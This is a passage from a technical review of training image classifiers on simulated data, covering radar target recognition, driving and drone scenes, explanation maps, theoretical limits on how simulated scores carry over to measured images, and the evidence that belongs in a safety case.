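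In another test, the team cut the measured vehicles out of SAMPLE and placed them on varied MSTAR ground. The full method was again the most accurate for every network, reaching 93.5 percent with ResNet18. Adding only noise lowered ResNet18's accuracy in this test from 79.7 to 76.0 percent, so a correction that helps on one kind of measured ground can lower accuracy on another.

### Combining two radar simulators

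Errors in the echoes themselves are harder to randomise, because an engineer may not know what the errors are. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images from two simulators that simplify the physics differently. MOCEM, the simulator from the earlier French study, searches the 3D model for shapes known to return strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and computes each echo with a formula. Salsa traces many rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground, and adds up whatever returns to the radar.

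The team gave both simulators the same vehicle models and materials, and used the same randomised training method for both. The resulting networks scored as follows on measured MSTAR images:

| Simulator used for training | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.58% |
| Salsa | 86.35% |
| Both | 87.91% |

Camus and colleagues suggest that the two simulators' errors partly balance each other. The two-feature example shows how this could work. Suppose one simulator draws the artefact with mean $3y$, as before, and the other draws it as pure noise. On images from the first simulator alone, a rule that uses only the artefact is right 99.9 percent of the time, and one that uses only the vehicle feature is right 84 percent of the time. On an equal mixture of images from both, the artefact rule drops to about 75 percent, while the vehicle rule stays at 84. Training on the mixture can therefore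 reduce the errors that the artefact causes on the second simulator's images by increasing the weight on the vehicle feature.

This protection has two limits. A flexible network may learn to recognise which simulator produced an image, and use the artefact only on images from the simulator where it works. Two simulators can also share errors. MOCEM and Salsa both used a single 3D model per vehicle, so any mistake in its shape appears in both sets of images, and combining them does not make the network less likely to learn it.

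The gain over Salsa alone was 1.6 points, or about 50 of the 3,203 test images, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs. The networks trained on both simulators also had more varied images to learn from. The 5.8-point difference between the two simulators is stronger evidence that the choice of physical approximation matters, because the vehicle models, materials and training method were the same.

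In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues isolated the effect of echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Using Salsa alone, they made training sets that differed only in these echoes. They trained three networks on each set with a given ground surface.

| Echoes between vehicle and ground | Accuracy on MSTAR |
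|---|---|
| None | 77.9% |
| From flat ground | 79.4% |
| From one rough surface (nine versions) | 82.3–86.4% |
| From all nine rough surfaces, chosen at random | 86.5% |

Perfectly flat ground acts like a mirror and produces echoes that are too regular. Of the rough surfaces, one resembling moderately rough bare soil did best. Simulating only that surface gave 86.4 percent accuracy, but the team could identify it only by testing on measured images. A more varied simulation that mixed all nine surfaces gave the same accuracy without anyone needing to know which was best, and averaging the predictions of five networks trained this way raised it to 87 percent.

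The follow-up also warns against removing everything that a map highlights outside the vehicle. In this experiment, training without the background echoes gave 77.9 percent instead of about 86. An engineer who deletes those echoes after seeing a bright patch on the ground beside a tank could therefore make the model worse.

### Training an image generator on map distances

Map distances can also serve as a training signal for the images themselves. Safaei and colleagues tried this with the ten image generators they used to test Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), the distance between a model's maps of paired images. They kept the driving models frozen and trained the generators to minimise

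$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \beta D_{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\text{DFF} + \lambda_c\,\text{C-DFF}.$$

Here $L_{\text{image}}$ is the generator's ordinary loss, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the difference between the driving model's outputs on the two images, and C-DFF is the version of the distance that groups the map by object type. One generator used only the ordinary loss. Three added the output difference, three emphasised DFF, and three also used C-DFF.

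None of the nine guided generators produced significantly smaller map distances than the ordinary one on the 96 test pairs, after correcting for multiple comparisons. For each driving model, the best guided generator reduced the distance by at most 0.11 standard deviations. The confidence intervals extended to about 0.25 in either direction, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

The three generators guided by the steering model also produced badly distorted images. These images scored about 0.25 for similarity to the intended images, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.59 for those from the ordinary generator.

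An earlier study by the same team had found an improvement, but it adjusted a few generator settings instead of retraining the whole generator, and it used different test pairs. Safaei and colleagues can't say which change explains the different result. The training signal may also have been too crude, because they saved time by computing maps during training with a shorter search and a larger target change in output than in the final evaluation. The null result therefore doesn't rule out better ways of using map distances.

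### Better maps without better accuracy

A correction may improve the maps without changing accuracy on measured images. In the two-feature example, an artefact accounts for three quarters of the gradient map but does not reduce accuracy on measured images, where it is always 0. After domain randomisation, the vehicle accounts for the entire map, but accuracy stays at 84 percent.

A network can also replace one false cue with another. If an engineer randomises the ground, the network may start relying on the unnaturally smooth hull of one vehicle class. The explanation map then highlights the vehicle instead of the ground and looks much better, but the network still depends on an artefact of the renderer.

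A penalty on background gradients can also favour outputs that have levelled off, where the gradient is small even though the network may still depend on the background. This may be one reason why the penalty that produced the best pneumonia maps in the chest X-ray study left the network no better than guessing.

The radar images from Kim and colleagues are a milder example. In their sample SHAP maps, ResNet18 trained without changes responded heavily to the ground, while the version trained with noise responded mostly to the vehicle. The version trained with noise still misclassified 38 percent of measured images. The version trained with brightness curves alone relied on a few bright points, which looked like a narrower basis for a decision, but it misclassified only 10 percent.

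Outputs can also improve when the maps do not. One of Safaei and colleagues' generators, guided by steering maps, raised output agreement for the drivable-area model from 0.38 to 0.58, while the average distance between that model's maps grew slightly. To find out whether a correction worked, the engineer should therefore test accuracy on new measured images and repeat the original edit on the retrained network. If inserting the old cue still changes the network's answer, the network still uses that cue, whatever its map looks like.

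## What a diagnosis says about reliability on measured images

After correcting a network, an engineer still has to decide whether to trust it on measured images. Much of the evidence usually comes from simulated tests, and how much those tests should count depends on whether they can guarantee anything about measured images.

### When a simulated score carries over

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied this for two-class problems in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* They had image generators in mind, but the mathematics also applies to simulators. Their guarantee needs two conditions:

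- *A shared label rule.* An image has the same probability of each label whichever source it comes from, so $P_{\text{sim}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)$.
- *A bounded ratio.* No image is more than $C$ times as common among measured images as among simulated ones, so $p_{\text{real}}(x) \le C\,p_{\text{sim}}(x)$.

Let $e$ be the amount by which a network's error rate exceeds that of the best possible rule. Under the shared label rule, a departure from the best rule on a given image costs the same in both sources. Under the bounded ratio, that image is at most $C$ times as frequent among measured images. Therefore

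$$e_{\text{real}} \le C\,e_{\text{sim}}.$$

If $C$ is 10 and the network makes 0.5 percentage points more errors than necessary on simulated images, it makes at most 5 points more than necessary on measured ones. Odunlami and colleagues also prove that, as the training set grows, the bound on the error shrinks as fast as it would with measured training images, up to a constant factor.

A simulator-only cue can break either condition. In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the artefact $x_2$ is pure noise on measured vehicles. A value of 3 then indicates one class in the simulator but neither class on measured vehicles, so the label rules differ. If $x_2$ is instead always 0 on measured vehicles, the label rule is the same in both sources, but the ratio is unbounded because a simulated vehicle practically never has a value of exactly 0.

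The bounded-ratio condition is hard to satisfy for images in general. A noiseless renderer with 20 adjustable settings can produce only a 20-dimensional family of images, in a space with one dimension per pixel. Sensor noise moves measured images in every direction of that space. Odunlami and colleagues make a similar point about generators that build each image from a short list of numbers, and doubt that anyone can verify the condition in realistic settings.

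A domain classifier gives a rough check of how much the distributions of simulated and measured images overlap. Two distributions have no overlap exactly when some rule separates them without error, so if a trained classifier is right almost every time, there is probably little overlap, though a finite test cannot prove it. The images may still look alike. For example, if every simulated pixel had an even brightness value and every measured pixel an odd one, nobody would see the difference, but a simple rule could separate the two sets perfectly. The task network may therefore still work on measured images when the domain classifier is perfect, but its score on simulated images cannot guarantee that it will.

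### A failure that no simulated test can reveal

If $x_2$ is again always 0 on measured vehicles, the rule $x_1 + 3x_2 > 0$ is right for 84 percent of them. A second rule, which gives the opposite answer whenever $x_2$ is exactly 0 and the same answer otherwise, is still right for 99.9 percent of simulated vehicles but for only 16 percent of measured ones. Testing on simulated vehicles, however many, would not distinguish the two rules.

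Odunlami and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the two sets of images do not overlap, a flexible enough family of networks contains a network that is nearly as good as possible on one set and nearly as bad as possible on the other. Explanation maps of simulated images can miss such a failure too, unless the altered copies used to compute them resemble measured images.

The researchers then built such a network. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts. A domain classifier separated the photographs from the generated images almost perfectly. They trained another classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. It misclassified at most 0.5 percent of generated images but 99.25 percent of photographs.

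This network exists only because its training set contained mislabelled photographs, and Odunlami and colleagues write that normal training would almost certainly never produce one like it. They also trained 90 networks of 14 types in the ordinary way, on generated images alone. Networks with higher error on generated images tended to have higher error on photographs too. For the generator with the closest relation, a straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the error on photographs.

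Since the two sets hardly overlap, this relation must come from how networks extend their answers to unfamiliar images. A further theorem makes the idea precise. Suppose the network's score $f$ changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance between images, and the true log-odds of the label, $f^*$, by at most $L^*$. If the network gives the best possible answer on a simulated image $x$, it also does so on every image within a distance of

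$$r(x) = \min\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right).$$

For example, if the score is 2 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's answer cannot change within a distance of 4. The excess error on measured images is then at most the share of them that lies outside all these neighbourhoods. For deep networks, the known limits on $L_f$ are usually so loose that the neighbourhoods are tiny, and nobody knows $L^*$. The theorem helps explain why training on simulated images can work, but it rarely gives a usable bound on the error.

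### Over 1,700 models trained on game-engine images

A correlation across 90 networks, some much weaker than others, doesn't show that simulated scores can pick the best of several good ones. Rüter (2026), in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, provides better evidence on this, and with simulated rather than generated images. For this study at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), he trained over 1,700 model variants on pictures from game engines and tested them on measured ones. There were three tasks:

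- *Refuelling:* find the drogue, the basket at the end of a tanker aircraft's fuel hose.
- *Driving:* label every pixel of a street scene, with KITTI as the measured data and Virtual KITTI 2 as the simulated data.
- *Drone:* label every pixel of a rural landscape seen from a low-flying drone.

Each network had a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and an architecture around it, which turns the features into boxes or pixel labels. Rüter varied one part at a time and, for each combination, kept the training settings that gave the best score on measured images. The table shows the difference, in points, between the largest and smallest synthetic-to-real gaps.

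| Task | Different backbones | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | 17.3 | 3.5 |
| Driving | 15.1 | 8.6 |
| Drone | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Rüter concludes that the choice of backbone matters more than the choice of architecture. His comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because he tried 9 to 15 backbones but only four architectures at a time, and a larger group tends to have a wider range of scores. Newer backbones were not reliably better. ResNet, from 2015, gave the best measured scores on the refuelling and drone tasks.

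Networks that scored higher on simulated images generally scored higher on measured images too, but the strength of the relation depended on the task. All scores are out of 100. On the trend lines through all variants, ten extra points on simulated images corresponded to 8.4 extra points on measured images for refuelling, 5.4 for driving and 2.3 for the drone. Some networks fell far from these lines.

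| Task | Architecture and backbone | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | Faster R-CNN, Wide ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 80.4 |
| Refuelling | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 80.9 |
| Refuelling | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 88.5 | 70.5 |
| Refuelling | FCOS, ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 78.2 |
| Refuelling | Faster R-CNN, MobileNetV3 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Driving | UPerNet, Swin-S | 67.0 | 57.5 |
| Driving | UPerNet, Swin-B | 66.8 | 58.0 |
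| Driving | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 65.1 | 46.3 |
| Drone | UPerNet, Twins-SVT-B | 82.0 | 35.1 |
| Drone | FCN, ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 48.5 |

The VGG-16 and FCOS detectors differ by 0.2 points on simulated images but by 7.7 points on measured ones. MobileNetV3 scores more than 10 points below VGG-16 on simulated images but almost 7 points above it on measured ones.

If a developer chose among Rüter's best variants for each task by simulated score alone, they would lose only half a point of measured performance for refuelling and driving, but 13.4 points for the drone. The loss might well be larger if they chose from all variants, because Rüter had already used measured images to narrow the choice.

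The way Rüter built the simulated tests may explain part of this difference. The simulated test images for driving came from a scene that was not in the training set, while those for the drone came from the same distribution as the training images. He gives this as the probable reason for the drone's larger gap. Networks that have learned the peculiarities of particular scenes also score worse on a withheld scene, so testing on one should rank networks more reliably. Developers can easily do the same by holding out whole scenes, or images from a second simulator.

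Rüter also tested 25 ways of altering the colours, noise or sharpness of the training images. For these, he reports the relative change in the measured score instead of the gap. The table gives the median change across networks for some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Refuelling | Driving | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes of colour, brightness and contrast | +1.8% | +6.0% | +4.8% |
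| Random shifts of red, green and blue | +0.9% | +3.5% | +5.7% |
| Motion blur | +5.8% | +2.7% | −1.6% |
| Blur as if through textured glass | −0.4% | −13.8% | −7.9% |
| All 25 together | −3.7% | −17.1% | −15.2% |

Only the two colour alterations in the first rows raised the median on all three tasks. Rüter takes this as evidence that unrealistic colours cause part of the gap. The altered colours were often less realistic than the originals, so the alterations probably worked as domain randomisation. But on the driving task the first alteration helped most with vehicles, and Rüter points out that real cars come in many colours. Varied colours might therefore have improved the networks' performance on cars even if the simulator's colours had been perfectly realistic. Running the frozen networks on recoloured measured images would be a more direct test.

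Training on simulated images can be the right choice even when the gap is large. For refuelling, a detector trained on simulated images scored 78.1 on measured ones, and 82.6 with motion blur, while the same detector trained on 414 measured images scored only 64.3. For the drone, training on 652 measured images gave 67.0, against 49.5 for simulated images. All these experiments used measured validation images to choose which version of a network to keep, so a team without any measured images should expect lower scores.

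### Equal simulated scores, different rules

Rules that use different features can score equally well on simulated images, as with the stars and moons. Suppose a vehicle feature $x_1$ and an artefact $x_2$ both follow $N(3y, 1)$ in simulated images, but $x_2$ is noise, $N(0, 1)$, in measured images.

| Rule uses | Expected errors on 1,000 simulated vehicles | Accuracy on measured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
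| $x_1$ only | about 1 | 99.9% |
| $x_2$ only | about 1 | 50% |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | about 0 | 98.3% |

A test on 1,000 simulated vehicles could not reliably tell these rules apart. The rule that a network learns also depends on its design, the training algorithm and chance. Odunlami and colleagues showed the effect of chance using points in a plane instead of images. They moved the region of the training points away from the region of the real points in steps. At one distance, the best training runs reached the lowest possible error on the real points, while the worst were no better than guessing.

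Radar networks trained on simulated images also vary from run to run, so developers should test the network they intend to use. Explanation maps can help them decide which candidates to test first. The gradients of the three rules in the table are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so their maps would differ even though the rules could not be told apart on the simulated test.

### Evidence in a safety case

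Before regulators or customers accept an autonomous machine, its developers may have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is safe enough. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a way to write the part about simulated and other artificial data. Their example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks the track in camera images. They require two things:

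$$|S(D_{\text{real}}) - S(D_{\text{sim}})| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \Delta(A_{\text{real}}, A_{\text{sim}}) \le \varepsilon_2.$$

Here $S$ is the network's score on a dataset, $A$ is the distribution of activations in chosen layers, and $\Delta$ is a distance between distributions. Specialists in safety, AI and railways set the thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ in advance. Both datasets should contain the same mix of weather, objects and other conditions, and enough images for reliable statistics.

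Schnitzer and colleagues include the second requirement, that the network process measured and simulated images alike, because a comparison of scores depends heavily on which images are in the datasets. If the network meets this requirement, similar scores are less likely to be a coincidence. The concern is justified, since a network's outputs can agree on paired images even when it relies on different evidence in each.

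A network that is equally bad on both datasets meets the first requirement, so the safety case also needs a minimum score on measured images. The second requirement has the same limits as the earlier comparisons of activations and domains. A network can fail it because of a difference that later layers ignore, and can meet it even when the ground predicts the vehicle only in the simulator. Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their two measurements are sufficient.

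Explanation maps, together with edits that confirm what the network uses, could supplement the activation test. A safety case could then include a specific claim that an auditor can test, which a few plausible heatmaps don't provide. An example is "replacing simulated ground with measured ground lowers accuracy by less than 2 points".

Researchers rarely check their explanations. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 medical-imaging studies published between 2020 and 2025. Only 68 of them, or 42.5 percent, reported any evidence from explanation methods, and those rarely compared it with experts' annotations. They judged 60 of the 160 to have a low overall risk of bias. The reviewed studies used generated images, mostly from GANs, so the figures may not apply to studies that use physical simulators. Even when a map matches the annotations, the model may still rely on a false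 cue inside the annotated area.

The review also supports testing on measured images. Networks trained only on generated images generally did worse than networks trained on real ones. For outlining organs or lesions, a common overlap score was lower by a median of 10.2 percent.

### Finding a cue, finding none and testing on measured images

A confirmed simulator-only cue is good evidence against trusting a network on images that lack the cue. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence in the network's favour, because the search may have missed it. Suppose that half of all networks trained on a certain simulator depend on a harmful cue. Suppose also that a careful investigation, including edits, finds the cue in 60 percent of those networks and wrongly reports one in 5 percent of the others. After a positive finding, the probability that the network depends on a harmful cue is

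$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 92\%.$$

After a negative finding it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 30\%.$$

A positive result raises the probability that the network relies on a false cue from 50 to 92 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to 30 percent. Planting known cues gives an estimated detection rate of 60 percent here, which is probably optimistic. Even a network that relies on no false cue can fail on measured images that contain something absent from the simulations.

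A small test set of measured images directly estimates how often the network is wrong, which no map can do. The classifier trained on swapped labels would pass any test on generated images, but it would have about a 99 percent chance of misclassifying the first photograph it received. The rule that uses only $x_2$ in the table of three rules would classify ten measured vehicles in a row correctly less than once in a thousand tries. If a network makes no errors on $n$ independent measured images, its true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, so sixty images without an error put the limit at about 5 percent.

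Small test sets are less useful for comparing good networks. If two networks have true accuracies of 80 and 85 percent and make unrelated errors, the difference measured on 100 images has a standard error of 5.4 points, which is larger than the true difference of 5 points. The images must also be independent. Sixty views of one tank on one field are closer to one independent test than to sixty. Developers who use a test set to choose among many variants need a second set for the final test.

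A test on measured images also covers only the conditions in which those images were recorded. Explanation maps and edits can help choose those conditions. If they suggest that a radar network depends on the brightness of the ground, the next measured images should include wet, dry and snow-covered ground, even if most existing images show grass.
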